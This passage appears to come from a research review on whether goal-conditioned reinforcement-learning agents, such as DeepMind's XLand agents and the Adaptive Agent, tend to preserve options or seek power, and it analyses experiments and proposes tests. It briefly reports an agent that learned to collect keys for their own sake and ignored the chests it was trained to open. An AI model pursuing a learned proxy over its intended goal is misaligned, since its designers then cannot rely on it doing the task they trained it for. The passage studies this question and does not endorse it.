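Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His counterexample has four prizes. In one position, the agent rules out one prize and receives one of the other three at random. In the other, it picks one prize to receive with probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6. An agent that likes every prize except one does better in the first position, where it is certain to get a prize it likes, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent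 that likes only one prize does better in the second position, where its chance is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Ranking the two positions by power therefore can't predict both agents' choices.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want this unless they had to give up too much to get it or could expect to do very well without it. In less extreme cases, an observer needs to know something about the agent's goals. Experimenters who train a goal-conditioned agent often know this because they choose the training goals. In a small enough environment, they can also work out how many of those goals share a route.

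### Offering a costly route

An agent that takes an option-rich route only because it leads to its goal behaves like one that values options, as long as that route is the best one. To separate them, an experimenter can make the option-rich route worse for the stated goal. In the altered hub example, the experimenter gives one of the prizes behind the hub its own door and tells the agent to fetch that prize. The door is worth 1 and the hub 0.7. An agent that went to the hub only for its prize should now use the door, while one that puts enough value on having other prizes within reach should still go to the hub.

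Changing the delay would show how much return the agent will give up to keep more options. With γ at 0.9, going through the hub lowers the return by 0.1 if it takes one extra step and by 0.19 if it takes two. If the agent accepts one extra step but refuses two, it behaves as if the additional options were worth between 0.1 and 0.19.

The route through the hub has to be worse for the stated goal once everything is taken into account. For example, a robot that stops to charge its battery may be improving its chance of arriving. The hub must also contain no useful information, and no further task should follow. The agent needs experience with doors like the new one. Otherwise it might go through the hub because it doesn't know that the door leads to its prize.

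An agent might also go to the hub out of habit, if that was where it always found this prize in training. To check, the experimenter can close off the other prizes behind the hub, make sure the agent knows they are closed, and leave the delay unchanged. An agent that went there for the options should switch to the door, while one acting from habit should keep going to the hub.

The power theorems and the replies to them are theoretical, and none of these works reports offering a trained agent this choice. Thorstad describes the nearest experiment they discuss, in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys and then placed it in levels with plenty of keys. The agent collected keys and ignored the chests. This looks like the robot going out of its way for a master key, since every extra key could open another chest and the agent gave up reward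 to get it. But the agent had a single task and no choice of goals, and Thorstad explains its behaviour by saying it had come to want keys for their own sake. Adding visibly broken keys would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that wants keys for the chests they open should leave the broken ones behind.

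## What did DeepMind's XLand agents do once they were told their goals?

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained DeepMind's XLand agents in a simulated 3D playground and gave each agent its goal at every step. Unlike the key-collecting agent, these agents could receive any of more than a billion billion goals. They still did several things that seemed to depend little on the goal, such as moving objects around until something worked.

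The study is now out of date as a demonstration of what agents can do. DeepMind's later SIMA 2 agent can navigate and solve problems across several virtual worlds, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. But Stooke and colleagues described their training method and their agents' failures in detail, and tested what happened when an agent's goal changed mid-episode.

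### A known goal and a hidden reward

An XLand episode places up to three players in a walled landscape with floors at different heights and ramps between them. The players can pick up cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position.

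A goal combines simple physical relations, such as being near an object, seeing it, holding it or having it on a particular floor. For example, a goal might be "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or see the other player". Relations joined by "and" must all hold at the same time, while "or" separates different ways to satisfy the goal. Stooke and colleagues call each way an "option", and they use "option switching" to mean that an agent moved from one way to another. An agent can do this without keeping any other outcome within reach, so "goal alternative" is a clearer name than "option".

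The agent earns a reward of 1 on each step when its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. At each step, the agent receives a small image from its viewpoint, a few readings such as whether it is holding something, its last action, and its goal. Its inputs never include the reward or the other players' goals. The agent therefore knows exactly what counts as success, but has to judge from the images whether it has succeeded.

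The XLand agents receive each goal as a grid of numbers that encodes its relations, so they are goal-conditioned but not instruction-conditioned. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), describes the goal as text, but a commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* warns against thinking of it as language.

Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Ten seconds of play is 75 steps, and 0.99⁷⁵ is about 0.47, so a ten-second detour on the way to a goal would roughly halve the discounted return. An agent that often took such detours to keep unneeded outcomes within reach would have lost a lot of reward in training.

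### Five generations of agents

Most XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a given agent anything, so the training program generated candidate tasks and tried each one several times, with the agent and with a player that acted at random. It kept a task only if the agent was unlikely to score very well but likely to beat the random player, and the random player did badly. It adjusted the thresholds for these tests during training. In later generations, the tasks that passed had stronger opponents, more competition and fewer goal alternatives.

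This filtering selects training tasks that the agent can sometimes solve but hasn't mastered, so a habit of trying things out is more useful than it would be in a random sample of tasks.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. After the first generation, new agents started out by learning partly from imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations earned reward for satisfying a goal and then for undoing it, while the last three earned the ordinary reward. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, and the agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

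The final agent earned at least some reward on 95 per cent of the test tasks, which it had not trained on. Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for people. Most of these tasks required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

DeepMind also divided the agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best score that a fixed group of earlier agents could reach. The final agent's median was 112 per cent of that estimate, and it reached at least 82 per cent on nine tenths of the tests. On a separate set of 42 hand-written tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, its average return was 585 out of a possible 900. This is at least 65 per cent of what an optimal agent could earn, but the agent's policy may still have been well short of optimal on some goals.

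### Shuffling, throwing, seeking and switching

In one episode that Stooke and colleagues describe, the agent was in a large open room with three cubes. Its goal was to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple one but not near each other. The solution was a line with purple in the middle. The agent first brought the cubes together. After about ten seconds, with black and yellow too close to each other, it turned to look at the cubes and started to rearrange them. It did this repeatedly until, about 50 seconds into the episode, it happened on a correct arrangement. It looked at the cubes again and stopped moving them.

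Looking at the cubes is information gathering, because the agent receives no reward signal and has no other way to find out whether to stop. The shuffling is a trial-and-error search, though the episode doesn't show whether the agent used earlier attempts to guide later ones. The shuffling doesn't preserve options, since the agent could move the cubes just as easily at the end as at the beginning.

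Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may generally fall back on this kind of experimentation when it can't work out a solution directly. If so, experimentation could appear with many different goals without contradicting the separability argument, which assumes that the agent also knows how to reach its goal. The agent in the room with the cubes didn't know how to reach its goal. DeepMind made this situation much more common in XLand 2.0 by hiding some of the rules from the agent.

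In another episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but the world had no ramp. In training, the world generator had always provided a way up. The agent walked around the block below the pyramid and then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place and used it as a ramp.

Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent might have been looking for a ramp underneath the objects, which would be information gathering. Or it might have learned to disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do, which would be a crude form of exploration. The slab's landing gave the agent access to more places and might well have raised a measure such as empowerment, but the agent needed the upper floor for its current goal. We could conclude that it valued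 access for its own sake only if it built a ramp to a floor it didn't need, even though this delayed its goal.

There is much less evidence for the claim that agents sought out other players. Stooke and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent would find another player to gather information about "its state irrespective of its goal", but they give no figures or worked example. It isn't clear whether "its goal" means the agent's or the other player's. If agents do this whatever their own goal is, the behaviour is generic information gathering, which makes sense in a world where another player can take the object an agent needs. It doesn't keep more outcomes reachable, and the time it takes may reduce what the agent can still do in the episode.

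The introduction also mentions agents using the removal gadget on a player holding an object relevant to the agents' goal, whatever that player intended to do with it. This helps the agents reach their current goal, so ordinary competence is enough to explain the behaviour.

The word "option" makes the switching episode the easiest to misread. The agent's goal had three alternatives, including putting the black pyramid on the orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The sphere was behind the agent at the start, so the agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. About two and a half seconds into the episode, it saw the sphere. The network's estimate of the reward from the sphere alternative rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

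A goal that can be met in more than one way can give an agent a reason to keep more than one outcome reachable. Suppose that in the hub example two of the four prizes satisfy the goal, but one of those two, chosen at random, is missing. An agent that can't tell which one is missing has a one-in-two chance of success with either door. If it can see the prizes from the hub, the hub is worth 0.7, so it should go there even though it knows its goal. This option value comes from uncertainty about the world, and access to the two prizes that don't satisfy the goal adds nothing to it.

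The agent in the switching episode gave up nothing to keep its alternatives open. It set off for the orange floor, saw a better option and changed course. It needed the pyramid for both alternatives, so carrying it took no extra effort. The agent made sensible use of new information that it seems to have come across by chance.

In a separate experiment, Stooke and colleagues measured which of two ways to meet a goal agents chose over many episodes. The agent could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while another player wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away. Playing against copies of themselves, agents with more training were more likely to avoid the contested sphere, although this didn't necessarily increase their average return. This is good evidence that they learned to avoid conflict, but not that they learned to preserve options,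 because an agent that picks the uncontested sphere hasn't kept the other one available.

The cube, ramp and switching examples each come from a single episode that Stooke and colleagues chose to describe. DeepMind also published clips of agents using objects in several ways to reach the same pyramid, and says that such behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently. Selected examples can show that an agent is capable of a behaviour, but not how often it occurs or whether it varies with the goal.

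### Falling into the chasm

If the agents had learned a general preference for keeping options open, they should have avoided places they could never leave. Stooke and colleagues tested them on hand-written tasks where the target object was on the far side of a chasm that the agents could not get out of. The agents needed to build a ramp across, but they fell in and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

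An agent at the bottom of a chasm has lost access to almost everything, including its current goal. Even an agent that cared only about the target object should have stayed out, so falling in was a failure of competence as well as a failure to preserve options. Stooke and colleagues point out that training contained no inescapable regions, and suggest that the agents assumed they could not get trapped.

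This leaves two explanations for the falls. The agents may have had no general tendency to preserve options, or they may have had one but failed to recognise that a chasm would trap them. The falls are evidence against a tendency that extends to unfamiliar dangers, but they don't rule out one that applies only when an agent can recognise what it could lose.

The first explanation seems more likely, because training gave the agents little opportunity to learn such a tendency. If an agent can always walk back, no route permanently closes off a place. XLand did have other kinds of loss, such as wasted time and objects taken by another player, but these mattered to an agent that knew its goal only when they affected that goal.

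In another hand-written task, the agent had to keep a purple sphere from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, without holding it. The final agent often trapped the sphere between its body and a wall, then stayed still, giving up freedom of movement to collect reward for the rest of the episode. This was probably the best strategy for its goal, so the result doesn't show what the agent would do if keeping its options open meant losing only a little reward. But it does show that any general tendency to keep moving or keep options open was too weak to make the agent leave.

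### What the network kept track of

To deliberately keep a goal alternative available, an agent would need to track whether it was still available. Stooke and colleagues looked for this kind of information inside the network. They recorded the network's internal activity across many test episodes and arranged the recordings so that similar patterns were close together. They then checked whether they could identify facts about the episode from a pattern's position, and counted a fact as present if this method identified it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 per cent.

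The network's activity clearly showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state, even though the network had no reward input. It also showed when the agent was in such a state and had correctly judged every relation in the goal alternative it was satisfying. Stooke and colleagues then looked in three parts of the network for a sign that the agent had correctly judged all the relations in its goal, including those in the other alternatives, but found none. They concluded that the agent mainly attends to whatever matters for the alternative it is pursuing.

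This is only weak evidence against option-keeping. The test looked for a signal that all of the network's judgements were correct, and a network could hold useful information about an alternative without such a signal. At every step, the network also estimates how much reward it would get by pursuing each of the goal's alternatives until the end of the episode. In the switching episode, the estimate for the yellow sphere rose before the agent changed course, so the network must have kept some track of an alternative it wasn't pursuing.

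All of these alternatives were part of the agent's current goal, so a network that monitored them all closely might only have been finding the easiest way to satisfy that goal. Evidence of option-keeping across goals would be something like a record of whether the agent could still reach objects its goal didn't mention, together with a tendency to act when it was about to lose access to them. Stooke and colleagues didn't test for this.

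### Changing the goal in the middle of an episode

In training, an agent kept the same goal throughout each episode. To test how it handled a change of goal, Stooke and colleagues used 500 test tasks with simple, single-relation goals, in which the other players did nothing. Each episode lasted 1,350 steps instead of 900. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, when its score was ignored, and a different goal for the remaining 900. The researchers compared its performance on the second goal with and without a memory reset at the moment of the change.

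The two scores were almost identical. The agent could switch goals without having been trained to do so, which fits the idea that a goal-conditioned policy is retargetable by design.

But the result doesn't show that the agent kept its options open during the first 450 steps. If a world has no traps and nobody else is moving the objects, an agent can pursue its first goal as directly as possible and still reach the second.

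The comparison could not have detected option-keeping anyway. Stooke and colleagues describe resetting only the agent's internal state, so the agent presumably continued from the same position, with the objects where it had left them. Anything it had done in the first part of the episode to keep later goals reachable would have helped it equally with or without its memory. An option-preserving agent would also have given up some reward on its first goal, but the experimenters ignored that part of the score.

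If the agent had spent the first 450 steps gathering information about its surroundings in case its goal changed, it should have scored higher than an agent with no memory of those steps. Their similar scores give little sign that it did. However, the tasks may have been too easy for such knowledge to matter, or the agent's memories of its first goal may have interfered and cancelled out the benefit.

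The design of the network may also explain some of the flexibility. The part that remembers what the agent has seen does not receive the goal, which enters afterwards and selects which parts of that memory to use. Stooke and colleagues separated the two so that the network could estimate the value of each goal alternative without replaying the whole episode several times. They think the separation may also explain why the agent copes so well with a new goal. Because the memory stores information without access to the goal, it may keep things that the current goal doesn't need. Any flexibility that comes from this design doesn't require the agent to give up reward.

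### Rewards for undoing a goal

The reward used in the first two generations, which Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play, complicates any conclusion about the agents' habits. An agent whose goal was to hold a purple sphere earned reward for picking the sphere up, then for putting it down, then for picking it up again. At each step t, the agent received |r_t − r_{t−1}| instead of the ordinary reward r_t, so it earned 1 whenever the goal changed from unsatisfied to satisfied or back.

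DeepMind introduced self reward-play because the ordinary reward can make an agent too cautious. An agent that can't see its reward may already be earning it, so moving anything could stop the reward. Self reward-play encouraged agents to interact with their surroundings and helped them earn reward on many more tasks. By the end of the second generation, the best agent could get some reward on 91 per cent of test tasks, though its scores were often low.

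Self reward-play trained the agents to reach the next change in the goal's state quickly, but gave them no direct incentive to make sure that another change could follow. Whenever the goal changed state, the method set the discount factor to zero, so rewards after that point had no influence on how the agent learned from its earlier actions. For example, if the goal was to have a sphere on a low floor and the agent dropped it somewhere it could never be picked up again, the agent would still receive full credit for satisfying the goal. The later reward it lost by being unable to undo this would not count against the drop. This makes it less likely that the method taught the agents to prefer states they could undo, which would be a form of option preservation.

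It is a much more serious confound for experimentation. Agents that spent two generations earning reward by changing things would plausibly learn to move objects about when they had found no better option. The third generation learned partly by copying the best agent from the second, and each later generation copied the one before it. Agents copied only at steps that did not follow a reward, and the final agent shuffled cubes and threw slabs in those same situations.

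Imitation may not be the only reason the habit of moving things around when stuck survived. Each period of imitation lasted 4 billion steps, a small fraction of the 200 billion that DeepMind gives for an agent in the final generation. From the third generation onwards, the agents earned only the ordinary reward, which would tend to remove habits that greatly reduced it. But an agent that is already stuck loses little by moving things around, and it may sometimes reach its goal by chance.

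Training agents without self reward-play could help separate these explanations. Stooke and colleagues removed it from an early generation and found that agents earned reward on fewer tasks, but they did not report whether the agents still experimented in the same way.

### The missing unconditioned agent

All five generations of agents received their goals as input, so the study has no unconditioned agent for comparison. It can't show whether being told the goal made the agents less likely to preserve options.

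Training the same network with its goal input left blank would not be an adequate comparison. An XLand agent never sees its reward, so without the goal it could not find out what it was supposed to do. Like the agent in the hub example that never learns which prize is valuable, it would have no reason to keep its options open. If it kept none open, that would not be evidence that giving an agent its goal changes anything.

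A better comparison would hide the goal from one agent for the first 450 steps, giving it a reason to keep several outcomes within reach, and tell another agent its goal from the start in the same worlds. Those worlds would need some places that are easy to enter and impossible to leave, and both agents would need to encounter such places in training to learn what getting trapped means. The difference between the two agents would show how much their behaviour depended on not yet knowing the goal. If the informed agent also avoided closing off places it didn't need, the experimenters could test whether it would still do so when the route reduced its reward.

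## Why did the Adaptive Agent experiment when it knew its goal?

An agent can know its goal and still not know which task it faces, because a task also includes the rules of the world. Suppose the delivery robot knows its parcel is for office 14, but on the way it has to open a fire door with one of two unmarked buttons. Knowing the destination doesn't help it choose a button, so it has to press one and see what happens.

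Let m stand for the rules, and V_{g,m}(π) for the expected reward of policy π under goal g and rules m. The best average reward for an agent that knows its goal but not the rules is:

E_g [ max_π E_m [ V_{g,m}(π) ] ]

The maximum is inside the average over goals but outside the average over rules, so the agent can choose a different policy for each goal but needs a single policy for all the rules it might meet. That policy can respond to what the agent observes, so learning about the rules early may be useful. The hub example had the same structure when a sign in the hub showed which prize was valuable, except that the agent was learning its goal rather than the rules.

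DeepMind deliberately created this kind of uncertainty in XLand 2.0, an extended version of its 2021 playground. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA) there.

### Rules that transform objects

The main addition to XLand was a system of production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition holds, the new objects replace the ones in the condition. If the list is empty, the original objects disappear and nothing replaces them.

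Goals became simpler. Each one is a single relation, such as holding a black cube, or the negation of one. AdA receives its goal as numbers, like the 2021 agents. It also receives a description of the production rules, but the environment can hide parts of this in three ways:

- It can hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that the rule exists.
- It can hide one object wherever that object appears in the rules.
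- It can hide the relation in a condition, so that the agent knows which objects matter but not what to do with them.

A training episode consists of one to six trials of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial, the environment resets to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces. AdA's memory carries over between trials and resets only when the episode ends. The network's parameters don't change during an episode, so any improvement between trials has to come from this memory. AdA also receives as input the number of trials remaining and its reward from the previous step, which the 2021 agents didn't receive.

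The program created a training task by linking one to four production rules into a chain that leads to the goal. It then added as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up objects the goal needs and produce only irrelevant ones. Bauer and colleagues included these dead ends to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could find.

Self reward-play, which may have given the 2021 agents a habit of moving things around, can't explain AdA's experiments. The main single-player agent learned partly from a smaller teacher network for its first 4 billion steps, but that teacher had learned from scratch with the ordinary reward. But training did favour experimentation by concentrating on tasks where the agent's predictions of reward were still inaccurate in the last trial.

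### What happened over repeated trials

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had not trained on. They scored its last trial against the best result of a version of AdA that had trained further on those tasks. With more trials, AdA's score improved on over 80 per cent of the tasks, and the largest gain came from adding a second trial. With only one trial, it did as well as an agent that had trained only on single-trial episodes.

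The researchers also wrote 30 single-player probe tasks and compared AdA with 100 people, who had first completed 23 practice tasks. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable, because the human players reported lag that may have slowed them down. People also solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, such as one that required using one object to push two others together.

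In the probe task "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA's goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. The landscape also has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it either made the cube or reached a dead end. After a dead end, it could no longer make the cube in that trial, but the objects returned in the next trial and AdA remembered what had happened. Once it found the right combination, it collected those objects more directly in later trials. By the eighth trial, its score was close to that of the version with further training.

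Bauer and colleagues call this hypothesis-driven exploration. The rising scores show that AdA used what it had learned, but not how it chose what to try. An agent that combined objects at random and remembered which combination worked would also improve. In either case, the experiments serve the current goal, since AdA can't hold a black cube without finding out how to make one.

### Does experimentation stop when the agent knows the rules?

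If AdA experiments to learn the rules, it should experiment less when it can already see them. The appendices to *Human-Timescale Adaptation* describe several probe tasks that could test this. "Irreversible Production", which has several dead ends, has one version with all its rules hidden and another with all of them visible. So does "Small Workstation", where the agent must combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. "Wrong Pair Disappears" has an intermediate version that hides only the input objects.

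Bauer and colleagues plotted AdA's reward on each of these tasks, but they didn't report a measure of how much it experimented, such as the number of combinations it tried. Reward is a poor substitute because a player may know every rule and still score badly. For example, AdA could solve "Small Workstation" when the rules were visible, but people couldn't, probably because the objects are hard to control.

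The best available evidence comes from tests in which Bauer and colleagues let a teacher control AdA's body for the first trial while AdA continued to receive its usual inputs. In one task, AdA had to bring together two objects of the same colour, and only one of three hidden rules was useful. Without a demonstration, AdA tried different objects. After a demonstration, it triggered the correct rule immediately and got a perfect score. When the solution required three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring.

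AdA stopped exploring when it already had the information and continued when it had only part of it, which suggests that it was gathering information rather than following a fixed habit. However, a demonstration shows the agent what to do as well as how the world works, so AdA may have been copying its teacher. Counts of AdA's experiments in the versions with visible rules would help distinguish these explanations, because visible rules provide the information without a demonstration to copy.

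Some of AdA's behaviour looks like habit. In one pair of navigation tasks, the agent briefly sees a cube and then has to choose between two paths. The tasks differ only in whether the goal is a black cube on the left or a yellow cube on the right. AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, and in one example it walked to the black one, which was a dead end. Bauer and colleagues suggest that during training it had acquired a preference for black cubes or for objects on its left. This preference did not depend on the goal, but following it neither gathered useful information nor preserved options.

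### Learning to act on a belief

AdA's training method is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent with memory trains on many tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this should produce experiments. The training program draws a task θ at random and doesn't tell the agent which one it has drawn. After some history h of actions and observations, certain tasks are more plausible than others. When the agent receives a new observation o, their probabilities change according to Bayes' rule:

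P(θ | h, o) ∝ P(θ | h) · P(o | θ, h)

The network doesn't have to calculate these probabilities explicitly. Over many episodes, the observations that follow a given history occur as often as Bayes' rule predicts. A network that learns to earn the most reward after each history therefore acts as if it held the right beliefs.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this by training a small network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. If every bias is equally likely at first, the best predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. After two heads and one tail, for example, the probability is 60 per cent. This predictor has to store the numbers of heads and tails so far, but not their order. The network's internal states formed a very similar pattern, although the researchers hadn't given it the formula.

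A policy that earns the highest expected reward given such beliefs is called Bayes-optimal. An agent following it runs an experiment if the expected gain in reward from the information is greater than the expected loss from running the experiment, so it needs no separate drive to explore. The agent counts rewards only up to the end of the episode. It therefore doesn't gather information for use in later episodes, or keep outcomes reachable that can't affect its reward in the current one.

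In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the optimal behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks and four were bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The trained networks' predictions and slot-machine rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

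This result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that one or both may fail in more complex tasks. AdA's training had not converged after about five weeks. The theory gives a good explanation of why AdA experimented, but it doesn't guarantee that AdA experimented the right amount.

### When an experiment is worth its cost

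A simplified version of "Wrong Pair Disappears" has two pairs of objects. One pair makes the cube, which is worth 1 for that trial. The other pair destroys everything the agent needs, until the next trial. At first, the agent doesn't know which pair is which.

With one trial, the agent has a one-in-two chance of making the cube. With k trials, its expected reward on the first is still 0.5, but that trial reveals the answer, so it earns 1 on each of the others, for an expected total of k − 0.5. If it had no memory, or if the rules changed after every trial, its expected reward would be 0.5 each time, for a total of k/2. Over six trials, learning from the first trial raises the agent's expected total from 3 to 5.5.

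The agent loses nothing by running this experiment, because trying one of the pairs is also the best it can do in the first trial. The probe task "Two Doors" works similarly. The goal object is behind one of two doors at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one in each trial.

Now suppose the agent can collect a safe prize of 0.6 in any trial. With only one trial, it should take the safe prize rather than a one-in-two chance of 1. With two trials, taking the safe prize twice brings 1.2, while experimenting brings an expected 0.5 and then 1, for a total of 1.5. An optimal agent would accept a lower expected reward in the first trial because it knows a second will follow.

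Bauer and colleagues tested whether AdA gives up reward in the first trial for information it can use later, by comparing its first-trial scores in episodes with one trial and episodes with eight. The scores were almost identical, so they found no sign that it does. They suggest that not giving up early reward may be the best policy for XLand 2.0 tasks, where a safe alternative may be rare, or that discounting may have made AdA too focused on early rewards. AdA can still benefit from experimenting within a single trial, because it earns reward for every step after it achieves its goal.

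Trying the wrong pair teaches the agent which pair makes the cube, but removes the option of making one in that trial. Suppose that, instead of a safe prize, there is a sign showing which pair is right, and that reading it reduces the reward for that trial from 1 to 0.7. An agent that reads the sign first keeps both pairs intact until it knows which to use, so it preserves its options even though it already knows its goal. Over six trials, it earns 5.7 on average, compared with 5.5 if it guesses.

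If the objects didn't return after each trial, caution would be worth much more. A wrong guess would then leave the agent with nothing for all six trials, so guessing would be worth only 3, compared with 5.7 for reading the sign. AdA never faced losses on this scale, because its world reset after 40 seconds at most. Its training gave it a reason to avoid dead ends only within a trial, and even then to protect only objects that might help with the current goal.

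### Exploration without a reward for exploring

AdA combined many features, so it is hard to tell which of them led it to experiment. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) removed such features one at a time in much simpler environments. They proposed that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if its environment stays the same for several episodes, it remembers earlier episodes, and its training gives it credit for rewards in later ones.

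They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. The two environments were a set of three slot machines and Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to find a goal without falling into holes. On their scale, random behaviour scores 0 and perfect behaviour scores 1.

| Training and test conditions | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
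|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New environment after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Shortest memory tested | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later episodes | About the same | 0.41 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without a recurring environment or memory. But they judged exploration mainly by reward, and an agent can explore without getting any benefit from it. For comparison, they tested Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by design. It samples a plausible reward for each machine, based on the results so far, and picks the machine with the highest sample. When the environment changed after every episode, Thompson sampling also did no better than random behaviour. The agent's low scores therefore show that exploration no longer increased reward, but the agent may still have been exploring.

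Rentschler and Roberts provide more direct evidence from Frozen Lake, where they recorded where the agent spent its time in one grid. In the first three episodes, it spent about 9 per cent of its steps in holes. From the eighth episode onwards, the share dropped to 0.2 per cent, and the agent was reaching the goal. In the standard version of the game, a fall ends the episode, so these early falls are another case of an agent losing its options while learning something useful. The pattern comes from ten runs, and Rentschler and Roberts note that in some runs the agent never found the goal or kept walking into walls.

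The slot-machine result in the last row of the table is the most surprising. An agent whose training gave it no credit for later episodes had no incentive to gather information for them, yet it did about as well as before. Rentschler and Roberts think its estimates varied with the contents of its memory in a way that resembled Thompson sampling. They haven't established this theoretically, and the effect was weaker in Frozen Lake. If they are right, an agent can appear to gather information deliberately even though training never rewarded it for the information, so seeing an agent experiment isn't enough to show why it does.

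### Newer environments with hidden rules

Comparing AdA with other agents is difficult. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the work that led to AdA, reports that the main studies used different environments and different performance measures, which they often did not define clearly. A convincing test of whether agents experiment less when they can see the rules would have to use the same environment and measure for agents that can see the rules and agents that can't.

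Researchers outside DeepMind can now run such tests with little compute. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source version of XLand on a flat grid, with millions of ready-made tasks and simple agents that train at millions of steps per second. Its tasks still combine goals with production rules. In the *ARM-FM* (2025) experiments, for example, the agent doesn't know the rules, and the objects start in random positions.

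*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses the same environment to train agents on goals they set for themselves, before testing how well they adapt to new tasks. It has two sets of a million tasks each. In the easier set, the agent can achieve its goal without triggering any rules first. In the harder set, it may have to trigger up to two rules, and up to two others may lead to dead ends. If agents experiment only when they need to learn the rules, an agent that can distinguish the two sets should experiment much less in the easier one.

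*OpenSocialJax* (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents. The rules for making tools, earning rewards and regrowing resources are hidden and change with every episode, so an agent has to work them out while others use the same resources. According to the paper, how language-model agents infer such hidden rules is still underexplored.

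## What does an agent do when it is unsure what its goal or instruction means?

The Adaptive Agent had to discover some of the rules of its world, but its goal was clear. Other agents may be given ambiguous goals. Suppose the delivery robot is told to take the parcel to "the office at the end of the corridor", and the corridor has two ends. The robot has a goal as an input but still doesn't know which office will bring a reward, so it may again have a reason to keep both within reach.

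This uncertainty can come from ambiguous wording or from the program that turns an instruction into numbers. That program may lose part of the instruction, for example by keeping the floor and dropping the room number. The goal may also be unlike any the agent met in training. Even an exact goal can then be hard to interpret, as it was for Schaul and colleagues' network in the room it had not trained on.

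### How sure does the agent need to be?

In the hub example, suppose the agent reads its goal as "prize 2" and is right with probability p. The door to prize 2 is then worth p. If a sign in the hub shows which prize is valuable, the hub is worth 0.7 whatever p is. The hub is the better choice when p is below 0.7. This rule also covers the earlier cases, where p is 1 for an agent told its goal and 0.25 for an agent with no information about it.

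Mistakes can also be worse than a missed reward. If a wrong door costs 2, the door the agent favours is worth p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. This is more than 0.7 only if p is above 0.9. In general, if the hub is worth d and a wrong door costs c, the agent should take the door only when

p > (d + c) / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.97, so an agent that is almost sure what its instruction means can still have good reason to check before doing something harmful that it can't undo.

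As before, the hub is useless without the sign. If a wrong door gives a reward of −2 and the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, it should stay when p is below 2/3. Staying keeps all four doors available, but the agent does this to avoid a loss and never uses the options it has kept.

A goal encoding that loses information has the same effect. If the encoding records only that the prize is one of the two on the left, p is 0.5 and the agent should go to the hub.

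### Acting on its own uncertainty

An agent can hedge at the right times only if its behaviour depends on how reliable its reading is. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time but treats every reading as certain always takes a door. Its average reward is 0.6, when it could have been 0.7. If a wrong door gives a reward of −2, the agent's average falls to −0.2.

Going to the hub every time is no solution if some descriptions are clear. Suppose half of them identify the right prize and the other half leave two prizes equally likely, with no cost for a wrong door:

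| Policy | Clear description | Ambiguous description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take a door | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always go to the hub | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go to the hub only when unsure | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The agent doesn't need to calculate a probability to follow the best of these policies, but its network must distinguish clear descriptions from ambiguous ones. A visit to the hub is therefore weak evidence of hedging by itself. It would be much better evidence if the agent visited the hub more often as its instructions became less clear.

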